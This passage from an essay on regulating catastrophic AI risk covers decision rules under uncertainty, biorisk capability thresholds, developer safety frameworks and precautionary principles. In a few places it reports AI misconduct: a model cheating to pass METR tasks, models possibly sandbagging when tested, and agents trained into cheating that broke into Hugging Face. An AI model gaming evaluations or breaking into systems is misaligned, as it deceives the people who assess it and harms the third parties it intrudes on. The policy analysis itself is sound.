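Elga first claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, as he acknowledged in an erratum, but critics say it gives odd advice in other cases. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both. The practical answer for a regulator is to assess connected decisions together. A single limit on everything a developer runs would allow for this, unlike a separate limit on each system.

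The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein doubt that the urn experiments justify special rules. They think people avoid the unknown urn out of a habit suited to everyday life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. An ordinary probability model that includes possible rigging explains the same choices.

This is a good argument against treating aversion to unknown odds as a basic principle of rationality, but a weaker one for being less cautious when AI developers present their own estimates. A developer chooses which systems to submit and which risk models to show, and attackers look for whatever the assessors missed, so the regulator has reason to suspect that someone has influenced the odds. She might do better to model that influence directly, where she can, than to assume the worst about everything.

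### When refusing is also risky

Refusing a system could also risk catastrophe, by leaving people without a tool for stopping cyberattacks or leaving the market to a less careful developer. If refusal carried no such risk, as assumed so far, comparing worst cases would be enough to decide against the system.

| If this is true | Annual risk if approved | Annual risk if refused |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a hidden flaw | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
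| The system is sound and would stop attacks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

The worst case is now the same for both options, so maxmin cannot choose between them. If someone described a way refusal could carry a risk of 1 in 90, the rule would favour approval, and a slightly worse scenario involving the flaw would make it favour refusal. The decision would depend on which side's analysts could imagine the worse scenario. Minimising regret, the largest amount by which a choice could turn out worse than the alternative, also gives a tie.

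The regulator can compare the options under each theory and calculate the break-even probability, at which approval and refusal carry equal overall risk. In the table, approval has the lower overall risk if the hidden flaw is less than 50% probable. If refusal carried a risk of only 1 in 1,000 when the system was sound, the break-even probability would be about 9%. Experts who disagreed about whether the flaw's probability was 0.1% or 5% would then still agree that approval was safer. They would need to judge only whether the probability was above or below 9%, without defending a single figure.

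If the break-even point lies within the range, a hedge may be better than either option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's first condition above implies this, since a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. Tossing a coin between approval and refusal would halve the worst expected risk to about 1 in 200. A more sensible hedge is to give access only to vetted defenders. If that kept the risk to 1 in 1,000 under both theories, it would be better than full approval or refusal under maxmin, although the risk would still be ten times the limit.

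Developers have an interest in describing refusal as dangerous, and some critics have an interest in describing approval as dangerous. If a regulator considers scenarios in which refusal leads to catastrophe, it should hold them to the same standard for inclusion as scenarios in which the system causes one.

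## Using measured capabilities in place of probabilities

Every rule in the previous section needs some estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even if it is only the top of a range. Producing one for each new AI model is slow and reopens the same arguments. A regulator can instead estimate once how the risk rises with some measurable ability, and then check only whether each new model has that ability. The measured ability is called a capability proxy, and most leading AI developers already base their safety decisions on one.

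### From a risk limit to a test score

Biology has some of the best data for trying the substitution that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In summer 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak would be in 2028, given various possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. An outbreak counted if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage.

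| Novices who succeed with AI's help | Median forecast of annual risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A government could turn these answers into a test in five steps:

1. Set the limit. Suppose it will tolerate a total outbreak risk of 0.5% a year.
2. Estimate the risk at several levels of ability, as in the table.
3. Find the level at which the risk reaches the limit. On a straight line between the first two rows, that is a success rate of 15%.
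4. Set the trigger lower, say at 10%, to leave room for error.
5. Test each new model, and require extra safeguards for any that brings novices to 10%.

After step 4, nobody has to estimate a probability again until the mapping needs updating. But the uncertainty remains, because the forecasters may be wrong about how ability affects risk, the trial may measure ability badly, and the safeguards may not bring the risk back down.

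### How uncertain the mapping is

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to map AI's biological abilities to risk. It reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters on the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

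Even the 0.3% is 30 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier examples, so a limit that strict could apply only to the risk that AI adds. By the median expert's estimates, AI that matches the virologists adds 1.2 percentage points, or 120 times the limit.

Opinions varied widely around the medians. The institute's summary gives error bars only for the median, which show how precisely the survey estimated it. Parry and colleagues' later survey, which had different participants and a slightly broader definition of the harm, shows the disagreement better. Its median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

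That spread carries over into the trigger. Suppose every forecaster expects the risk to rise in the same proportion as the median in the table above, and the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Whose forecast | Annual risk if 5% of novices succeed | Success rate at which the added risk reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | 33% |
| Median | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 5.15% |

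A regulator who agreed with the lower quartile could let AI raise the success rate more than sixfold before acting, while one who agreed with the median would have to act at almost any improvement. Whoever sets the trigger must therefore still choose between the median, the mean and an upper bound. That choice is easier to overlook here, because a company can announce that its threshold is "a 10% success rate" without saying whose view of the risk it is based on.

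*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups to map AI capabilities to risk. If AI helped ten more science graduates in every hundred to do the necessary laboratory work, and also helped with planning, the estimated annual risk of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without this help and 0.6% with it.

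The estimated ranges for the risk with and without this AI overlap heavily. Most of the uncertainty, such as how many people would want to attack, affects both figures in the same way, so the overlap doesn't show that the AI makes no difference. The ratio between the two figures is probably better known than either figure. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the absolute increase in risk, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

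The two mappings give similar increases in risk, a factor of five in the survey and about seven in Righetti's model. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti also co-wrote the survey and used some of its data to check the model's inputs.

Later events also tested the survey's mapping. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the mapping implies that the median expert's forecast should then have moved to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues' panel, surveyed after that result, still gave a median of 0.3%. The panel was made up of different people, many of them generalists, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that what experts say they would conclude from a test result is a poor guide to what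 experts conclude after seeing one.

### What happened when novices tried the work

The trial that the forecasters were predicting was much closer to real laboratory work than a benchmark of troubleshooting questions is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

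Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed all three, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group with only the internet. Before the results came out, the median forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey were 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%.

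AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9). A regulator who used that result as the proxy would think AI far more dangerous than a regulator who used the laboratory trial would. Experts had erred in both directions, expecting AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did and its practical help to come sooner than it did.

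Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions, and they know what to ask and how to spot a bad answer, while novices may not. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. However, in the one task where the researchers could check, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed.

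The trial does not rule out that AI helped. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI reached the step more often than the other group did. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

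The table below applies the forecasters' mapping to the core-sequence figures and compares the added risk with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The calculation uses an assumed success rate of 5% for novices without AI.

| Reading of the trial | Success rate with AI | Added annual risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates (0.79 times) | 3.9% | None | Passes |
| Model's central estimate (1.32 times) | 6.6% | About 1 in 3,100 | Fails |
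| Top of the model's range (2.35 times) | 11.8% | About 1 in 740 | Fails |

A bigger trial would narrow the range, but not enough for a limit this strict. On the median mapping, the added risk reaches 1 in 10,000 when the success rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Capability trials can support a coarse trigger such as 10%, but they cannot measure the small changes in ability that a strict limit allows.

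The result is also going out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills keep improving. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That response is sensible, because this was one small trial and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

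### When the score depends on the scoring

Studying novices in a laboratory is slow and expensive. Tests in which an AI works alone cost less, but their results can depend on decisions that have little to do with the AI's ability.

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of this kind. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated to get a passing score. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts.

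The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had to add safeguards once a model could handle 40 hours of skilled work, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below that limit under one scoring method and well above it under the other two. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 equals about a year and a half of progress. METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures would have been doubtful even without the cheating.

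How to count a task on which the model cheated depends on what the test is for. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace a programmer should count it as a failure, because the work didn't get done. For a safety test the answer is less clear, because finding a way round the scoring doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and getting round a safeguard is itself a worrying ability. Someone who wants an upper bound on the model's ability would leave the cheated attempts out or count them as successes. A regulator should choose the counting rule in advance, along with the rule for pooling experts' estimates.

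Test scores can understate a model's capabilities if the model underperforms when it detects that it is being tested, or if testers lack the tools and prompts that a determined attacker would develop. Scores can also overstate practical ability, as those on the virology test apparently did.

### "Cannot rule out" as an upper-bound test

Developers have dealt with doubtful measurements by applying stricter safeguards unless they can rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out this capability, as it had for earlier models, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 had it.

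OpenAI took the same approach that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the next level up, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the "Critical" rating.

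This rule is an upper-bound test applied to capability. Any test result is consistent with a range of possible abilities, and the rule compares the top of that range with the threshold. For example, four of the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial succeeded, which is consistent with a range of true success rates. If the threshold were 10%, the rule would compare the highest rate in that range with 10%.

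| Rule for adding safeguards | Figure compared with 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the ability is shown with 95% confidence | 1.8% | No safeguards |
| If the central estimate reaches the trigger | 5.2% | No safeguards |
| Unless the ability is ruled out with 95% confidence | 11.5% | Safeguards |

That trial included Opus 4. The low success rate does not show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary, because by this calculation a trial of that size could not have ruled out a success rate of 10%. With twice as many people and the same share succeeding, the upper figure would have fallen to about 9%, below the trigger. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because uncertainty raises the figure that is compared with the trigger.

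Astra shows how the rule can help, since a company that waited for proof would have carried on for more than three weeks under controls meant for a less capable model. But this is only one case, and the company was judging its own model against its own definition of "Critical".

The rule that developers apply safeguards unless they can rule out a capability has two gaps as a substitute for a risk limit. First, developers don't say how confident they must be to rule a capability out, so one that requires 60% confidence and another that requires 99% can both say they follow the rule.

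The rule is also cautious only about the measurement. If the threshold came from a median view of the risk, testing carefully whether a model has reached it doesn't make that view more cautious. Using upper bounds for both the measurement and the mapping from capability to risk would be too cautious, because caution compounds when analysts multiply cautious inputs. A regulator would do better to combine both uncertainties in a single distribution for the risk and then choose one figure from it. She would need the probabilities that the proxy was meant to avoid, but only when setting the threshold.

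The rule may also stop distinguishing between models. Once all leading models do well on the available tests, developers can't rule out the ability for any of them, and the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Capability tiers in the EU Code

The EU has built capability proxies into its Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks companies that sign the Code to set measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do, for each systemic risk they identify. The definitions may also include a model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company cannot run out of thresholds as its models improve.

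Companies must say in advance which safeguards each tier would require. They must also forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Regulators should treat those forecasts with caution, because most experts predicted that AI would match the virologists at least five years later than it did. Between full assessments, companies run quicker tests at set points, for example after a given amount of training.

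The Code also calls for a version of the mapping. Companies have to justify how their tiers, applied with a safety margin, ensure that each risk is acceptable, and separately estimate the probability and severity of harm. But they don't have to show which probability corresponds to which tier, so outsiders may find their tiers as hard to compare with a numeric limit as OpenAI's.

The EU's AI Office could close much of that gap with a small change. The Code already lets companies include risk estimates in a tier, so the Office could ask for one at each tier boundary, with its range. The estimates would be rough, but outsiders could compare them between companies and criticise them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that without such estimates, companies may unintentionally set their thresholds for different abilities at different levels of risk. For example, a company might be ten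 times stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons without knowing it.

Developers' frameworks have a similar structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds applied in sequence. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer judges qualitatively whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

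The baseline for these thresholds can also move. As of June 2025, Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Meta and Microsoft measured what a model added beyond the tools already available. With a moving baseline, each release can add a little risk and then become part of the baseline for the next one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". For example, ten successive models could each raise the success rate in the laboratory trial by two percentage points. Together they would take it from 5% to 25%, though none would look alarming compared with its predecessor.

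### Capability scores and safeguards

The main objection to capability proxies is that they cannot show how much safeguards reduce the risk. Developers usually test a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, as in the laboratory trial, to find out what it could do without them. Its score is then the same whether the company releases it with strong safeguards or lets anyone download it. The risk also depends on things that no test of the model can measure, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well society is prepared.

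Williams and colleagues' survey shows how large the missing part could be. The median expert estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but the measures remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Part of that reduction comes from screening by the DNA companies, which an AI developer doesn't control.

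Thresholds based only on capability can be too strict as well as too lax. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, with less attention to how likely that harm is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time didn't support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. AI models' scores on biology tests have risen a great deal since, but Hong and colleagues' trial supports the paper's underlying point that a high score doesn't mean a dangerous person would succeed with the model's help.

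Unlike the probability of a catastrophe, capabilities can be measured. Two laboratories can run the same test and compare results, and an outside assessor can repeat it. Koessler and her co-authors consider capability test results much less uncertain than risk estimates, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

This reply is convincing for models clearly below a well-chosen threshold. If a model can't usefully help an attacker even with its safeguards off, nobody needs to know how good the safeguards are. The proxy can then stand in for the probability, as long as the mapping behind the threshold is sound.

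Using measured capabilities in place of probabilities is much less convincing once a model has crossed the threshold, as Astra has in cybersecurity. A capability test can then show only that safeguards are necessary. In the influenza example, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk before any safeguards. Safeguards would have to remove about 99% of that added risk to bring it down to 1 in 10,000, but the median expert estimated that the proposed measures would remove about 90%. Whether the limit is met depends on how much risk the safeguards remove, which capability scores don't measure.

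Developers can also measure safeguards, within limits. If about 300 representative attacks all fail, developers can be 95% confident, by the rule of three described earlier, that the safeguards stop at least 99% of such attacks. But attackers can try again, so stopping 99% of attempts doesn't remove 99% of the risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through.

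## Whether a risk that cannot be quantified should count as intolerable

A regulator can measure a model's abilities and test its safeguards and still have no defensible estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the methods for assessing general-purpose AI too undeveloped for good quantitative analysis. The methods have improved since, but serious estimates remain far apart, as the earlier sections show.

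Some people say that a risk is intolerable if it cannot be quantified. Others say that the lack of a number shifts the burden of proof to the developer, or that it only creates a duty to learn more. The table shows how these views differ when a developer has good evidence of safety but no probability estimate.

| What the missing number implies | No evidence of safety | Good evidence, but no number |
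|---|---|---|
| The risk is intolerable | Refuse | Refuse |
| The developer must show safety | Refuse | May permit |
| People must learn more | Permit and study | Permit and study |

The best-known precautionary principles are milder than the position in the first row. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The declaration doesn't require anyone to stop a risky activity. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread statement, which goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

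The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a much stricter version, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some floor. For AI catastrophes, it would set the limit at zero. No system could meet that limit, and refusing a system might also leave some probability of catastrophe.

### When the worst case should decide

Judging options only by their worst outcomes is often foolish. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone following a worst-case rule would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

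The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, set out four conditions under which such a rule is reasonable:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
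4. Those outcomes are realistic.

For AI catastrophes, Gardiner's second condition is the hardest to meet. Refusing a model altogether might delay new medicines, which many people care about a great deal. But suppose the choice is between letting anyone download the model and keeping it on the developer's servers, and the hosted version provides nine-tenths of the benefits. Choosing the hosted version then gives up only the last tenth. Gardiner's conditions therefore support restrictions on irreversible release much better than they support a ban on development.

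The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so the value of new medicines wouldn't matter if extinction were a possible outcome. But the cautious option must then guarantee that extinction won't happen, and one country's refusal guarantees little if developers elsewhere carry on.

Greg Bognar, another philosopher, argues that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. He says that in the cases it covers, you would reach the same decision by treating all the possible outcomes as equally probable and choosing the option with the highest expected value. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't work for a numeric limit, because the resulting risk depends on how finely the analyst divides the harmless outcomes. If she lists only catastrophe and no catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 2, but if she splits "no catastrophe" into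 9,999 outcomes, it falls to 1 in 10,000.

*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project for another reason. It argues that no single rule captures precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, match people's intuitions better. That is a reasonable objection to using the worst-case rule everywhere, but a regulator can still use the rule where its four conditions hold.

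Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues for precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and uncertainty differs from risk with known probabilities. The first two would justify correcting for neglect even if everyone knew the probability. Only the third concerns missing probabilities, and it supports precautions but doesn't imply that every unquantified risk is intolerable.

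Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, recommend different responses to two kinds of uncertainty. If the possible damage is known and severe but its probability is unknown, their priority is to find out the probability. If both the damage and its probability are highly uncertain, they recommend a precautionary strategy. An attack with a known pathogen is closer to the first situation, and loss of control over a new kind of AI is closer to the second. An AI law might therefore need a different default for each.

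The most prominent call for a ban came in October 2025, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The statement gives no probability. It comes close to treating the risk as intolerable, but it allows the ban to end if those conditions are met.

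Broad consensus is hard to reach. Of the five assessors in the first section, three put the risk below 1 in 10,000 and two put it above. If one of those two joined the majority but the other still said 1 in 100, that might not count as broad consensus. Requiring consensus protects the public when the majority is wrong, but it also gives persistent dissenters a great deal of power.

### Moving the burden to the developer

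According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a developer with the burden of proof has to prove safety only to a certain threshold. Critics of precaution often assume that the developer would have to prove it with certainty, which the encyclopedia calls a misconception. Deciding what the threshold should be is harder.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that if products count as safe until proven otherwise, their makers may deliberately avoid gathering information. This matters for AI because developers control access to the models and to most records of their use. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. People who want regulation would first provide some evidence that serious or irreversible harm is possible, and the developer would then have to provide information about its product.

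In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI. A regulator would set a limit for each category of risk, and developers would have to show that their activities stayed below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for threats from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. None of the limits has a stated time period, so a developer couldn't tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to a year or to the lifetime of a model.

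The developer's evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as from the company's security and emergency plans. One proposed test would require a developer to pick out the deceptive models among, say, 100 that all behaved identically, using only tools that examine their internal workings. The paper reported in 2024 that research on these internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

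Even if a tool correctly classified all 100 models, and they were a fair sample, this would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 3%. A developer would need a lot of other evidence to support a figure of 1 in 100,000. If developers could not realistically gather enough evidence to satisfy the regulator, moving the burden of proof to them would amount to a ban.

Wasil and colleagues also argue that poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. Arithmetic partly supports this, since the mean risk rises with uncertainty if the median stays the same. But that calculation needs a probability distribution for the risk. Without one, poor understanding means that the risk could be higher or lower than people think, and showing that it is too high takes a separate argument.

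One such argument starts from what developers leave out of their safety frameworks. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but the views are the writers' own.) They found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, and none provided for estimating probabilities.

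They compare development to crossing a minefield. A company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it still can't detect. They say the frameworks do best at the first task and largely omit the last. A company that guards only against the dangers on its list in effect assumes that the total risk from everything else is acceptable.

In its March 2025 policy, which Collman and colleagues use as an example, Anthropic said it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. It also promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a claim such as "the risk from persuasion is below X%" would justify leaving persuasion out, but a lack of understanding doesn't.

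That criticism is sound, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding. Anyone who agrees doesn't need a special rule for risks that can't be quantified, because they already think the risk is far above any sensible limit. But a person can reject that belief and still ask companies to say how much risk they are assuming away.

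### Where precaution goes wrong

Sunstein is also the leading critic of the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which would require regulation whenever harm is possible, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost. He argues that this principle would forbid both regulating and not regulating, since either could cause harm.

The usual reply is that sensible versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel turns this reply into a procedure. You choose a safety target, then look for the weakest standard of evidence under which the principle doesn't forbid the precaution it recommends.

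Suppose the target is to avoid any event with more than 50 deaths, and a developer wants to release a tool that finds flaws in software. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, the precautionary principle forbids releasing the tool, because criminals might use it to attack hospitals, and also forbids withholding it, because hospitals might miss a flaw it would have found. Requiring evidence for every step of the harm can resolve this conflict. If tests show that the tool can break into copies of real hospital networks, and hospitals already have other ways to find the flaws, the principle supports restricting release and no longer forbids the restriction. But if the evidence for both dangers is equally good, the principle can't decide between them, and someone has to compare how large they are.

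Precautionary rules can also differ on which option is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm the animals that drink there. Someone who judges each option by its worst outcome would do nothing, because treatment could leave both a dead lake and harmed animals. Someone who wants to minimise the most they could regret would treat the lake, because losing it when they could have saved it would be worse than harming the animals for nothing.

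Another problem is that nobody can list every conceivable catastrophe. If a regulator assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 a year to each scenario she couldn't rule out, a hundred scenarios would use up the limit of 1 in 10,000. Adding one more would put the system over the limit, even if nobody had learned anything new about the system.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance equals eight, but no one can reliably distinguish between the two probabilities.

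Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made the most direct case against using such figures in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They argue that there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a probability, so the forecasts are subjective and nobody can properly check them. The expert ranges in the earlier section give this argument considerable support. But it applies just as much to very low estimates, so a developer cannot use it to justify saying that the risk is negligible.

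Critics in 2026 ask for a demonstrated route to harm. In the Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who disclaim special expertise in AI call for closer scrutiny of the steps to catastrophe and of the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. They apply that scrutiny to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. The agents then faced impossible tasks with almost unlimited computing budgets, in a poorly secured test environment with the usual commercial safeguards switched off.

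An account like this is useful because a regulator can check which of those conditions also hold in ordinary use. The essay goes too far in suggesting that such incidents are little evidence of danger because they happened in tests. It compares them to test flights, but these agents broke into a real company, and a test flight that damages someone else's building is also an accident.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends judging demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. It cites a precedent from 1942, when scientists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions would lose energy faster than they released it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

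This story supports precaution at least as much as it supports the critics. The people building the bomb accepted that they had to investigate whether the atmosphere could burn, even though nobody had shown that it could. They could settle the question because they had an equation from physics, while AI developers have no comparable theory. Even good calculations can omit something, as when bomb designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7 in 1954.

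It is reasonable to ask for evidence about the earlier steps on the route to a catastrophe, but not for a demonstration of the whole route, because demonstrating the last step would mean causing the catastrophe. An EU court took a similar position in 2002, after Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. EU governments feared that its use would spread resistance to related human medicines.

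The court held that regulators may not base a precautionary ban on a purely hypothetical risk, or on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But it upheld the ban Pfizer had challenged, which people often leave out when they cite the ruling, because the available scientific data adequately supported the risk, even though they didn't conclusively prove that it was real or how large it was. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard. By this reasoning, an AI regulator could act without a probability estimate if she had evidence of how a model could cause harm, but not merely because someone imagines that a new model might do something terrible.

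### Whether "unquantifiable" is true

All these arguments assume that the risk cannot be quantified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) says the deeper difficulty is an incomplete list of possible disasters, because nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise to identify more disasters that nobody had imagined.

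The simplest version of their model treats disasters as random events that happen at an average rate λ a year, each with a loss drawn from some distribution. If the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the chance that a given disaster costs more than a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/*m*). For rare events, the annual chance of at least one such loss is then about

λ × e^(−*T*/*m*).

Suppose underwriters expect one AI-enabled attack of a certain type every 100 years, with an average loss of $200 million. The annual chance of a loss above $1 billion is 0.01 × e^(−5), or about 1 in 15,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. If they raise their estimate of the average loss to $300 million, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,800, which is over the limit. Underwriters can produce a number, but a modest change in one input can determine whether the risk is within the limit.

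Anyone who estimates risk from detailed scenarios also has to decide how many unwritten scenarios each written one represents. Carpenter and colleagues open their paper with a real exercise in which a radioactive car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta. The detail helps an insurer work out the damage, but it makes the exact event extremely improbable. If underwriters gave that scenario a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, and there were 1,000 equally likely variations, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year.

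The Atlanta exercise comes from the US Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the programme costs only $4–7 million a year. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar programme for AI.

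As described, though, insurers estimate what the attack would cost if it happened, and the Treasury doesn't ask how likely it is. The cost estimates are useful for deciding how severe a scenario is and which defences to buy, but they don't show whether its probability is above or below 1 in 10,000. For a numeric limit, the 2025 proposal is more relevant because its underwriters would also estimate probabilities.

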